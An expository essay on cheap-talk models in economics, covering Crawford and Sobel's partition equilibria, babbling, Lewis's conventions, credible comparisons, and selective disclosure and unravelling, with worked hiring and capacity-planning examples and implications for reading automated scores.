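# Cheap talk and fixed message meanings: Crawford and Sobel's model and evaluation by AI

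## What gives a message its meaning

Cheap talk is what economists call communication that costs nothing to send, can't be verified and binds no one, such as a job applicant telling an employer that she works hard. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), set out the standard model, in which what a listener can learn from a message depends entirely on which speakers would choose to send it. Many other messages, such as blood test results, are informative because of how they relate to the facts, whatever the patient would like the doctor to think. *The Value of Context*, by Iakovlev and Liang (2024), drew this contrast in studying people who are evaluated by a human expert or an algorithm. The distinction also matters to anyone who relies on an automated score, because a score can be based on either kind of message.

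### States, messages and beliefs

In both kinds of model, a sender knows something about a fact that a receiver would like to know, such as how good a job candidate is. This fact is called the state, written θ. When it is a fact about the sender herself, economists also call it her type. The sender sends a message, m. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and then acts, for example by hiring or rejecting a candidate, or by treating a patient or waiting. Before any message arrives, the receiver has a belief about how likely each state is, called the prior.

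To learn anything from a message, the receiver also needs to know how often each message turns up in each state. Multiplying these frequencies by the prior gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of state and message. Bayes' rule then turns the joint distribution into a new belief:

P(θ | m) = P(θ) × P(m | θ) / P(m)

Here P(m | θ) is the probability of the message in state θ, and P(m) is its overall probability across all states. The result, P(θ | m), is the posterior, the probability the receiver should assign to state θ after seeing the message.

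In these models, the meaning of a message is the posterior it produces. Sobel (2007) uses the word in nearly this way in *Cheap Talk*, his lecture slides. The slides list three elements of the model: the sender's rule for choosing messages, the receiver's rule for choosing actions, and the "interpretation of message", which is the receiver's belief about the sender's type after receiving the message.

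People ordinarily use "meaning" in a different sense. Any English speaker can work out the literal meaning of "I am a good candidate" without knowing who wrote it. An employer who has read that sentence in every application that week understands it but learns nothing from it.

The two families of models agree so far, but they differ in what determines P(m | θ), the probability of each message in each state. In one family, this probability is a fact about tests, bodies or records that no player's strategy can change, so the message has an exogenously fixed meaning. In the other, it depends on the sender's strategy, so the message has an equilibrium-determined meaning.

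### A test and a word

Suppose that half of all candidates for a job are good and half are bad. The employer gives everyone a test, which returns "high" for 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones. For every 100 candidates the joint distribution looks like this:

| | Test returns "high" | Test returns "low" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Bad candidates | 15 | 35 | 50 |
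| All | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 55 candidates with a "high", 40 are good, so "high" means "good with probability 8/11", or about 73%. Of the 45 with a "low", 10 are good, so "low" means "good with probability 2/9", or about 22%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, equals the prior of one half. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes this as a fundamental property of Bayesian reasoning: nobody can expect new information to move their own belief in a particular direction on average.

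The names of the results don't affect their meaning. If the test returned "blue" and "green" at the same rates, "blue" would mean 8/11. The prior does affect it. If the same test is given to a pool in which only one candidate in ten is good, "high" means 8/35, about 23%, because most of the high results now come from the large group of bad candidates. A fixed meaning is therefore fixed only for a given pool of people, since it depends on the prior as well as the accuracy of the test.

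Suppose there is no test, and each candidate instead writes "high" or "low" on the application form. Writing either word takes no effort, the employer can't check it, and every candidate wants the job. Suppose also that the more likely a candidate is to be good, the more willing the employer is to hire them.

What the words mean now depends on who writes which words. That depends on how the employer will react, which in turn depends on what the words mean, so the reasoning is circular. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, defines it by three conditions. In every state, the sender sends only messages that are best for her, given how the receiver responds. After every message, the receiver takes the best action given the posterior. For any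 message the sender sometimes sends, the posterior follows by Bayes' rule from her strategy.

If candidates use the words at the same rates as in the test, 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones write "high". An employer who knows these rates infers that a candidate is good with probability 8/11 after reading "high" and 2/9 after reading "low". But then the 45 candidates who wrote "low" have made a mistake, since they could have written "high" just as easily and done better. If they all switch, all 100 candidates write "high" and 50 of them are good, so the employer's estimate stays at the prior of one half.

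The same argument rules out any other gap between the two words. If one led to a better posterior, every candidate would write it. So if both words are in use, they must produce the same posterior, and since the posteriors average out to the prior, that posterior is one half. Candidates could choose between the words by tossing a coin. If everybody writes "high", Bayes' rule gives no posterior for the unused word "low". The employer can then still believe one half after seeing "low", so no candidate has a reason to switch to it. Economists call an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them a babbling equilibrium.

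When a good candidate writes "high", she is telling the truth, but this doesn't help her, because a bad candidate would have written the same thing.

### When talk does carry information

Free, uncheckable messages can still be useful, depending on what the sender wants. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe Sally, who has either high or low ability, and a firm, Rayco, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. Rayco initially thinks the two abilities equally likely and wants to match the job to Sally's ability. In the first version, Sally wants the match too. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, where she would be under constant stress, and 1 from the undemanding one. Sally tells Rayco her ability, and Rayco is right to believe her because a lie would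 land her in the wrong job.

In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally gets 2 from it whatever her ability. She would now claim high ability in either case, so her claim conveys nothing, as in the hiring example. Sobel's slides state that, in the simple model, different types of sender must want different things from the receiver, or they will all induce the same action. The slides add that this rules out cheap talk in the labour market and about quality.

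That is a little too sweeping when there is more than one thing to talk about. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. She can't credibly say that both are excellent, but she can credibly say which is better, because she doesn't care which one the buyer takes. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, an applicant who wants any job at all could tell the truth about which of two jobs suits her better.

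Even where talk works, the particular words don't matter. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, and the outcome would be just as good, provided Rayco understood the code. She could even say "my ability is low" when it is high and "my ability is high" when it is low. All of these are equilibria, and so is one in which Sally talks at random and Rayco ignores her, although they have every reason to communicate. Farrell and Rabin find that last equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, but the three conditions for equilibrium do not exclude it.

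### Meaning by convention

Philosophers had recognised earlier that signals are arbitrary. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis asked how words could get their meanings by agreement when people would already have needed words to make the agreement. Bertrand Russell had mocked the idea of speechless elders meeting in parliament to decide that a cow should be called a cow. Lewis answered that no agreement is necessary. He first defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform so long as the others do. Examples are driving on the right and speaking Welsh in parts of Wales.

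Lewis applied this to what are now called signalling games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his main example, from the American Revolution. A sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs no lantern, one or two in the belfry to tell Paul Revere whether to go home, warn people of a land attack or warn them of a sea attack. Both men want Revere to do the right thing in each case. There are six ways to pair the three signals with the three states, and any of them would work. Two lanterns mean "by sea" only because the sexton hangs two when the soldiers come by sea and Revere acts accordingly, each expecting the other to keep to the code.

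In the terms of the later models, this is an equilibrium-determined meaning. The sexton's strategy sets the probability of each signal in each state, and after two lanterns the posterior probability of an approach by sea is 1. Evolutionary models examine how a population could arrive at such a code without planning it. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, found that, one special case aside, partial or perfect communication emerges with positive probability under selection, while states with no communication are always unstable. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

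In the lantern story, nobody has a reason to deceive. Lewis later proposed that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, and critics have objected that such a convention need not sustain itself. Drivers who expect others to keep right have reason to do the same, because hardly anyone wants a collision. But a speaker who expects to be believed has reason to tell the truth only if she wants others to believe it, and the bad candidate in the hiring example does not. According to Wolitzky's lecture, Thomas Schelling had already seen in 1960 how differently talk works under common and opposed interests, and Crawford and Sobel set out to study the cases between the two. They found that in these cases the sender can reveal roughly where the state lies but never exactly.

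### Why a reader of scores should care

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a person has a long list of characteristics, and an evaluator estimates the person's type from those that are revealed. The person may influence which ones the evaluator sees. Unlike the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, this person chooses between "messages whose meanings are fixed exogenously", through the joint distribution that relates characteristics to types, "rather than in an equilibrium". For example, a patient's choice to mention that she is fasting does not change how fasting relates to dizziness. The patient need not know this fixed meaning, and in the model she is unsure how the evaluator will interpret what she reveals.

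Much of the case for trusting an automated score rests on the same assumption. Someone collects past records, finds that 8 out of 11 candidates rated "high" turned out to be good, and applies that figure to the next "high" the software gives. The figure is correct as long as new candidates resemble the recorded ones in the proportion who are good and in how often good and bad candidates each get a "high".

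But suppose the software computes the score from a written application, and candidates learn which phrases it rewards. Good candidates still score "high" 80% of the time, but the rate among bad candidates rises from 30% to 70%. Out of 100 candidates, 75 now score "high", 40 of them good, so the posterior has dropped from 8/11 to 8/15, about 53%. If bad candidates come to score "high" as often as good ones, the posterior falls to one half, the same as for a word that anyone can write. The software hasn't changed, and the employer still sees "high". To know whether the posterior is still 8/11, the employer would have to find out how easily a bad candidate can now get a "high" score.

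## Crawford and Sobel: meaning settled in equilibrium

A job applicant who wants the post whatever her ability can say nothing useful about that ability, while a sexton who wants the right alarm raised can pass on everything he knows. Much advice falls between these two cases. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, describe a manufacturer choosing the capacity of a new product line that asks its regional manager whether local suppliers and crews are ready. Both sides want more capacity when local conditions are good, but the manager also gains from running a larger division, so she wants somewhat more than headquarters does. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much someone in her position can credibly say. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Green and Stokey pioneered the same approach in a paper circulated in 1981 and published in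 2007.

### The model of 1982

In this model the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver's action a is also a number, and both players' payoffs depend only on these two. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, restate the remaining assumptions. In each state, each player has one favourite action and likes other actions less the further they lie from it on either side. Both favourites rise with the state, and the sender's is always higher. The receiver knows all of this, including how far apart the favourites are, but doesn't know the state.

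Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium is then a partition equilibrium, in which the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. For given preferences, the number of intervals has a maximum, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. The equilibrium with one interval is called babbling, because the sender reveals nothing. The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to part of the original proof and corrected the proof. Wolitzky places the error in the step showing that an equilibrium with N intervals guarantees another with N − 1.

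Most applications use one standard case, which can be solved by hand. The state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the receiver takes action a, its loss is (a − θ)² and the sender's is (a − θ − b)². The receiver prefers the action θ, and the sender prefers θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. The receiver minimizes its expected loss by choosing the posterior mean of the state. If it knows only that the state lies in an interval, it chooses the midpoint.

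### Why the manager cannot tell the whole truth

Suppose the manager's bias is 0.05, she reports the state exactly, and headquarters believes her. If the true state is 0.60, headquarters sets capacity at 0.60. She would prefer 0.65 and can get it by reporting 0.65. She has a reason to exaggerate in every state below 1, so her reports stop being true and headquarters has no reason to keep believing them. Headquarters can't solve the problem by subtracting 0.05 from her reports, because she would then add 0.10.

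Exaggeration works here because the manager can lie by exactly as much as she likes. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, the only possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. A sender in state 0 who tells the truth gets an action 3/16 below her favourite. If she claims 1/4, she gets one only 1/16 above it, so she lies. But if the bias is less than 1/8, claiming the next state up overshoots her favourite by more than the truth falls short of it, so telling the whole truth is an equilibrium.

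When the states form a continuous range, the messages have to create the gaps. Take any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium. The sender prefers whichever is nearer to θ + b, so she is indifferent at a boundary state t, where t + b lies halfway between the two actions. She sends a message that leads to the lower action only in states up to t. The lower action is an average of those states, so it can't exceed t. The halfway point is therefore at least b above the lower action, and the two actions must be at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1, and the states that lead to each of them form an interval.

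### Solving for the intervals

Call the cut-offs between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and t_N = 1. After hearing that the state lies between t_(i−1) and t_i, the receiver chooses the midpoint. A sender exactly at the boundary t_i must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. If she strictly preferred the upper one, senders just below the boundary would prefer it too and would switch. Her favourite action therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

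t_i + b = ½ × [(t_(i−1) + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_(i+1))/2]

Rearranging gives

t_(i+1) − t_i = (t_i − t_(i−1)) + 4b

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). This total must equal 1, which makes ℓ equal to 1/N − 2b(N − 1). Adding up the first i intervals gives the cut-offs:

t_i = i/N + 2bi(i − N)

The first interval must have a positive length, which requires

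2bN(N − 1) < 1

Whenever this condition holds, the cut-offs form an equilibrium. Senders below a boundary prefer the lower message, those above it prefer the higher one, and the receiver can treat any unused message as one of those in use.

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467. Headquarters sets capacity at 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733, depending on the message it receives. A manager at the upper cut-off, 0.467, would like a capacity of 0.517, halfway between 0.300 and 0.733.

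The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the messages differ greatly in precision. A manager who reports poor conditions tells headquarters fairly precisely how poor they are, while one who reports good conditions reveals only that the state is in the upper half or slightly below. The top message has to be this vague because a more precise one would lead to an action that managers in middling states would lie to get.

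If the state lies in an interval of length ℓ, headquarters has an expected squared error of ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the overall expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the three intervals, or 0.0159. Under babbling, headquarters would always choose 0.5, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833. The manager's three vague messages remove about four fifths of that loss.

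Her bias doesn't raise the average capacity she gets. It is 0.5, as it would be if she told the truth or said nothing, because headquarters allows for her bias when it reads her messages. Her expected loss, which equals headquarters' expected loss plus b², is 0.0184. If she could commit to telling the whole truth, it would be only 0.0025. She would therefore make that commitment before learning the state, but once she knows the state, she has an incentive to exaggerate.

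The same formulas show how quickly talk deteriorates as interests diverge:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

Even with a bias of one hundredth of the range of states, the sender can distinguish at most seven intervals. At a bias of 0.20, she can convey only whether the state lies in the bottom tenth. At 1/4 or more, she can convey nothing, although she and the receiver still agree that higher states call for higher actions, and she still doesn't want the highest action when the state is low.

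### One game, several languages

The calculation determines the intervals but not the words used for them. If the manager says "low", "middle" and "high" for the three intervals, she could, like Sally with Rayco, swap "low" and "high" without changing the outcome, as long as headquarters interpreted them accordingly. She could still obtain only the same three actions, so she would have no new reason to lie. Wolitzky makes the general point by rewriting any equilibrium so that each message is the name of the receiver's response to it, which means the manager could say "0.300" instead of "middle".

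A different choice of equilibrium does change the outcome. With b = 0.05 there is also an equilibrium with two intervals, which meet at 0.4. In that one, suppose the manager says "low" below the cut-off and "high" above it. In babbling, suppose she says "high" in every state. Each row of this table concerns the same two parties, the same distribution of states and the same bias:

| Equilibrium | States in which she says "high" | Capacity chosen after "high" | Receiver's expected loss |
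|---|---|---|---|
| Three intervals | Above 0.467 | 0.733 | 0.0159 |
| Three intervals, words exchanged | Below 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.0159 |
| Two intervals | Above 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.0233 |
| Babbling | All | 0.500 | 0.0833 |

Even someone who knew everything about local conditions and both parties' preferences would need to know which equilibrium the parties are playing to work out what "high" means here. In the hiring example, the prior and the two error rates were enough to interpret the test result.

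An observer could learn the meaning from experience, by recording what the manager said and what conditions turned out to be. In the three-interval equilibrium, the observer would find that the state averages 0.733 when she says "high", and headquarters would be right to act on that figure. But the figure holds only while her incentives stay the same. If her bias rises to 0.10 and headquarters keeps choosing 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733, she says "middle" from 0.083 upwards and "high" from 0.417 upwards. The average state behind "high" falls to 0.708, and the averages behind the other two messages also fall below the values headquarters chooses. If headquarters corrects its reading, she shifts her cut-offs down again. After three rounds, the lowest message has dropped out of use, and the other two gradually settle at the only informative equilibrium for the new bias, with a cut-off at 0.3.

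Headquarters would do better to keep its outdated reading of the messages. Its expected loss with that reading is 0.0209, against 0.0308 in the new equilibrium, so it would commit in advance to the old three actions if it could. But cheap talk assumes that the receiver can't commit, and once headquarters has heard "high" and knows that the average state behind it is 0.708, it no longer wants to choose 0.733.

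Two recent papers study changes of this sort, where a message becomes more or less informative although the sender's information stays the same. In Jain and Roy's model, the manager wants more capacity when demand is higher, so a public forecast of strong demand makes what she says about suppliers less credible, even though the forecast has nothing to do with suppliers. In their main example, a study that fully revealed demand would let her convey five distinctions after bad news and none after good news. Headquarters does better with a vaguer study, which lets her convey four distinctions after one result and two after the other. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, apply the same reasoning to staff assessments. An employee who learns that the firm rates her potential highly wants more ambitious projects, which can make what she says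 about those projects less informative. A firm may therefore have reason to withhold assessments from both the employee and her manager.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Economists who apply the model usually assume that the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel argued for this informally. Before the sender learns the state, both parties prefer equilibria with more intervals, at least under a regularity condition that the standard case satisfies.

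Chen and colleagues do not find this persuasive, because the sender speaks only after she has learned the state, and by then her interests may have changed. There is always some state in which the sender likes babbling best. With b = 0.05, for example, a manager who knows that the state is 0.45 wants a capacity of 0.50. Babbling gives her that, while the three-interval equilibrium gives her 0.300.

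The usual tools for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that the sender never uses in equilibrium. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, every equilibrium outcome can also arise in an equilibrium where the sender uses every message at least occasionally, so the tools have nothing to restrict. In 1993 Farrell proposed instead that there are always unused messages and that the receiver must sometimes take them literally. In the standard case this requirement is too strong, because it rules out every equilibrium outcome whenever there is more than one.

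Chen and colleagues propose a milder condition, which they call "no incentive to separate". They argue that an equilibrium is plausible only if a sender in the lowest state, 0, would not want to prove her state even if she could. Everyone knows that the sender generally wants to seem higher than she is, so her claim that the state is 0 should be easy to believe. If she would gain by revealing it, the equilibrium depends on the receiver's refusal to believe her.

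With b = 0.05, a manager in state 0 wants a capacity of 0.05. If she confesses, she gets 0, which is 0.05 too low. Babbling gives her 0.50 and the two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.20. Both are further from what she wants than 0 is, so both fail the condition. The three-interval equilibrium gives her 0.067, which she prefers to confessing. The result doesn't depend on the particular bias. In the standard case, the lowest sender wants to confess exactly when the first interval is longer than 4b, which is also exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval exists. Therefore, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

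Chen and colleagues also derive the condition from small changes to the game that give messages a literal meaning, such as a slight penalty for lying or a slight chance that the sender is honest and the receiver trusting. They also require that higher states never lead to lower messages. They show that without this requirement, any equilibrium of the original game can survive in the version with honest and trusting players, if there are finitely many states and messages. They say they do not know whether the requirement matters in the version with a penalty for lying. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach the same equilibrium by eliminating dominated strategies and, separately, by letting players repeatedly adjust to one another, but they too allow only strategies that rise with the state.

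The condition also doesn't always select a single equilibrium. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and the bias is less than 1/4. Babbling fails the condition, but two other equilibria satisfy it. One reveals the state fully, and the other only separates 0 from the other two states.

None of this shows that two actual people will end up using the most informative language. Kishishita and Tsujita assume that they do. Jain and Roy give several reasons for expecting it, but concede that they can't rule out babbling and that their results would fail if the parties babbled. The selection argument puts an upper limit on how much a message could convey, given the sender's bias, but a reader still has to check what the message actually means.

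### A sender who always wants a higher action

The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, but not an unlimited amount. Most people being evaluated, however, want the best result available, whatever their true quality. An applicant, for example, wants the highest rating, the largest loan or the best chance of the job. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare introduces Crawford and Sobel's adviser by contrast with such an applicant, a worker who tells an employer that she is good.

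Suppose the receiver wants to match its action a to a single quality θ, with the loss (a − θ)² as before, and the sender's payoff rises with a in every state. As in the hiring example, if one message led to a higher action than another, the sender would never send the other, so every message in use must lead to the same action. That action is the average quality of the people who send the message. Since this average is the same for every message, it must equal the prior mean, and the receiver acts as if it had heard nothing.

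The proof does not depend on how quality is distributed or how many words the sender has. It also applies to long essays, so long as every candidate can produce every essay at no cost. A similar argument covers a decision to hire or reject. Every message must bring the same chance of being hired. If one message made the employer certain to hire, every other message would too, and the employer could have hired without asking. The same holds for rejection. Otherwise, the employer is undecided after every message and hires with some fixed probability, so it again gains nothing by listening.

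The proof concerns the receiver's actions, not its beliefs. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A candidate could say "extreme" if hers is below 1/4 or above 3/4, and "ordinary" otherwise. Average quality is 1/2 in both groups, so the receiver chooses 1/2 either way and she gains nothing by lying. The receiver still learns something true about her quality. If quality can only be good or bad, the receiver learns nothing, because two groups with the same average contain the same proportion of good candidates.

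### More than one thing to talk about

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders who care only about the receiver's action, not the state, such as salespeople on commission and politicians who want to be elected. As in the proof above, every message such a sender uses must be worth the same to her. But in some settings, different actions can be worth the same to her, or the receiver can respond in a way that makes them so.

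One of their examples is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and the lawmaker initially thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. He will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% confident that it is good. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. If it says nothing, he passes neither. If he simply believed its advice, it would always recommend the second reform, so he can't rely on what it recommends.

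In one equilibrium, the think tank makes its favourite recommendation less reliable. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and one third of the time when it isn't. After this recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% confident that the second reform is good, so he is indifferent about passing it and does so half the time. The recommendation is worth half of 2, or 1, to the think tank. It recommends the first reform only when that reform is good, and the lawmaker always follows this recommendation, which is also worth 1. The think tank therefore gains nothing by lying, and its payoff has risen from 0 to 1. If it had been able to commit publicly to the same pattern of recommendations, the lawmaker could have passed the second reform every time the think tank recommended it, and its expected payoff would have been 5/3.

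Lipnowski and Ravid generalize this. If the sender could commit to a way of releasing information in which every message gives her a payoff of at least s, and s is no less than she would get by staying silent, then ordinary cheap talk has an equilibrium that gives her exactly s. They prove this by taking each message that gives her more than s and making it less informative, moving the receiver's belief back towards the prior until the message gives her exactly s. The highest s that meets both conditions is the most she can get from cheap talk.

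The rule also explains why a sender who always wants a higher rating cannot gain from cheap talk about a single quality. The receiver's estimates average out to the prior mean, so however the sender releases information, at least one message must leave the estimate no higher than that mean. Her worst message is therefore never better for her than silence. Lipnowski and Ravid likewise find that in the think-tank example with only one reform, neither side can do better than with no information.

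Cheap talk about a single quantity can still be credible if the sender doesn't always want it to seem higher. In another of their examples, a broker earns a fee on every trade, so he wants an investor to change her holdings but doesn't care in which direction. Suppose her ideal holding is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, she now holds 0.5, and the fee is 0.1 per unit traded. The broker can credibly tell her whether the ideal is above or below 0.5, because he earns the same amount whether she then moves to 0.65 or 0.35.

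Comparisons between several qualities work in much the same way. The earlier example of the seller with two goods comes from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. They had already argued in *Clearly Biased Experts* (2008) that an expert whose motives are plain can speak credibly across several dimensions. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when the goods are equally promising beforehand, the seller can do no better with cheap talk than name the best one. With three goods and the same uniform values as before, naming the best one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 3/4.

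An applicant could do something similar. Suppose her skills in mathematics and writing are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If she says that mathematics is the stronger of the two, the employer's estimates become 2/3 for mathematics and 1/3 for writing. If her pay depends on the sum of the estimates, either statement brings the same pay, so she has no reason to lie, and the employer can give her the right tasks. If her pay depends on the higher estimate, she gains from the comparison because it raises that estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. If her pay depends on the lower estimate, the comparison cuts that estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, and she would rather say nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find more generally that whether such an expert gains from talking or does better to stay silent depends on the shape of her preferences.

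She still can't convey that both skills are high. The comparison is also fragile, since she tells the truth only because she gains nothing by lying. Wolitzky raises this doubt about all equilibria in which the sender doesn't care about the state. If the applicant even slightly prefers mathematical work, she will say mathematics is her stronger skill whether or not it is.

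## Choosing which fixed-meaning message to show

An applicant can't choose her test result the way she chooses her words, but she can often choose whether anyone sees it. She may retake a test and send only the best result, or leave a disappointing one out of her file. Every result she sends is genuine, and the test is as accurate as before. But an employer who applies the test's known error rates to what she sends will still draw the wrong conclusions, because those rates describe all the results that occur, including the ones she left out.

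### Retaking the test

The earlier hiring test returns "high" for 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, and half the pool is good. A "high" from a single test therefore means "good with probability 8/11", or about 0.73. Now suppose each candidate takes the test three times in private, and luck on one try doesn't affect the next. The application form has room for only one result, and every candidate submits her best.

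A good candidate has no "high" to send only if she gets three "low" results in a row, which happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. For a bad candidate the probability is 0.7³, or 0.343. So 99.2% of good candidates and 65.7% of bad ones send a "high", and

P(good | best of three is "high") = 0.992 / (0.992 + 0.657) ≈ 0.60

The same calculation works for any number of tries:

| Tries | Good candidates who send "high" | Bad candidates who send "high" | P(good) after "high" | P(good) after "low" |
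|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 65.7% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 97.2% | 0.51 | Below 0.0001 |

With unlimited free retakes, "high" ends up at one half, where it would be if candidates simply wrote the word on the form.

The figure of 8/11 is the right answer to a different question. If the employer picked one of the three results without looking, and it came out "high", the candidate would be good with probability 8/11. What the employer actually learns is that at least one of the three was "high". Writing r for the full set of results, the probability of a message in each state now has two parts:

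P(m | θ) = sum over r of P(r | θ) × P(m | r)

The test fixes P(r | θ), the probability of each result given the candidate's quality. The candidate controls P(m | r), the rule for turning results into messages. To interpret a message, the employer therefore needs to know this rule as well as the joint distribution of quality and results.

A naive receiver ignores the rule and still believes that a candidate who sends a "high" has a 0.73 probability of being good. After three tries, 82 out of 100 candidates send a "high", and a naive employer expects 60 of them to be good when only 50 are. After ten tries, 99 send one, and the employer expects 72 of them to be good, which is more good candidates than the whole pool contains.

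An employer who knows about the retakes may welcome them, because they make a "low" almost conclusive. Suppose the employer hires everyone who sends a "high". With a single test, it misses 10 good candidates in every 100 applicants and hires 15 bad ones. With the best of three, it misses fewer than one good candidate but hires 33 bad ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the single test is better. If missing a good candidate is three times as bad as hiring a bad one, the retakes are better, because the weighted total of mistakes is 34 rather than 45.

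### When a selected result is more informative

Results on a finer scale than "high" and "low" can behave quite differently. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether the highest results from a larger set are more or less informative than the same number of random ones. In their simplest case, an evaluator sees one mark, which equals the candidate's quality θ plus random noise. The mark is either a random draw or the best of k draws, and the evaluator knows k.

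Selection pushes the mark up, but an evaluator who knows k, the number of draws, can subtract the average boost. The mark's accuracy then depends on how widely the remaining noise spreads. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the best of ten draws has a standard deviation of about 0.59. Very high draws are so rare that the best of ten is fairly predictable, so the selected mark is a better guide to quality than the mark from a single draw. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.24 and the selected mark is a worse guide.

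The dividing line is a distribution called the Gumbel. Let F(x) be the probability that one noise term is at most x. The best of k terms is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^k. For the Gumbel, F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)), so

F(x)^k = exp(−k exp(−x)) = F(x − log k)

With Gumbel noise, the best of k draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by log k, so the evaluator can subtract log k and is no better or worse off. For other distributions, Di Tillio and colleagues look at the curve log(−log F(x)), which is a straight line for the Gumbel. If the curve is concave, as with normal or logistic noise, more tries help the evaluator in every decision problem of a broad class where higher states call for higher actions. If it is convex, as with exponential noise, more tries hurt. With normal noise, as the number of tries grows without limit, the evaluator's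 decisions become as good as if it knew θ. Unlimited retakes of the "high" or "low" test, by contrast, give the employer no information, because everyone scores "high" with enough tries.

These results depend on the evaluator knowing k. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about k tends to harm the evaluator, although a selected mark can still be better than a random one. They also found that even an evaluator that doesn't suspect selection can gain from it if it started out strongly inclined to reject, because the inflated marks lead it to accept more good candidates as well as more bad ones. This gain depends on two errors happening to offset each other, so it isn't reliable.

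### Silence as bad news

Now suppose the form has room for all three results instead of one, and the employer knows that every candidate has taken the test three times. Candidates can leave results out but can't alter them. A candidate with three "high" results is good with probability 0.95. With two the probability is 0.67, with one it is 0.18, and with none it is 0.02.

If nobody sends anything, the employer's estimate for everyone is 0.50. Candidates with two or three "high" results would do better to send them. Once they do, only candidates with one or none stay silent, and the estimate after silence falls to 0.12. Candidates with one "high" now do better to send it, because that raises their estimate to 0.18. Then only candidates with no "high" stay silent, and the estimate after silence falls to 0.02. The employer treats any missing result as a "low", because a candidate with another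 "high" would have sent it.

A form that contains a single "high" therefore means 0.18. The same form meant 0.73 when only one test was taken, and 0.60 when it showed the best of three tests and had room for only one result.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, established it with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data, x, about a product of unknown quality θ. He may report them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but his report can't be false. The buyer buys more the higher she expects the quality to be, and the salesman earns more the more she buys. The proof that he ends up revealing everything relevant takes three steps:

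1. Whatever his data are, the salesman could report them exactly, and the buyer's estimate would then be E[θ | x], the expected quality given the data. So the report he actually makes in equilibrium must lead to an estimate at least that high.
2. The buyer knows his strategy and uses Bayes' rule, so her estimates average out to the prior mean. The exact estimates E[θ | x] also average out to the prior mean.
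3. If one quantity is never below another and the two have the same average, they must be equal. The buyer's estimate is therefore always the one she would have reached with all the data in front of her.

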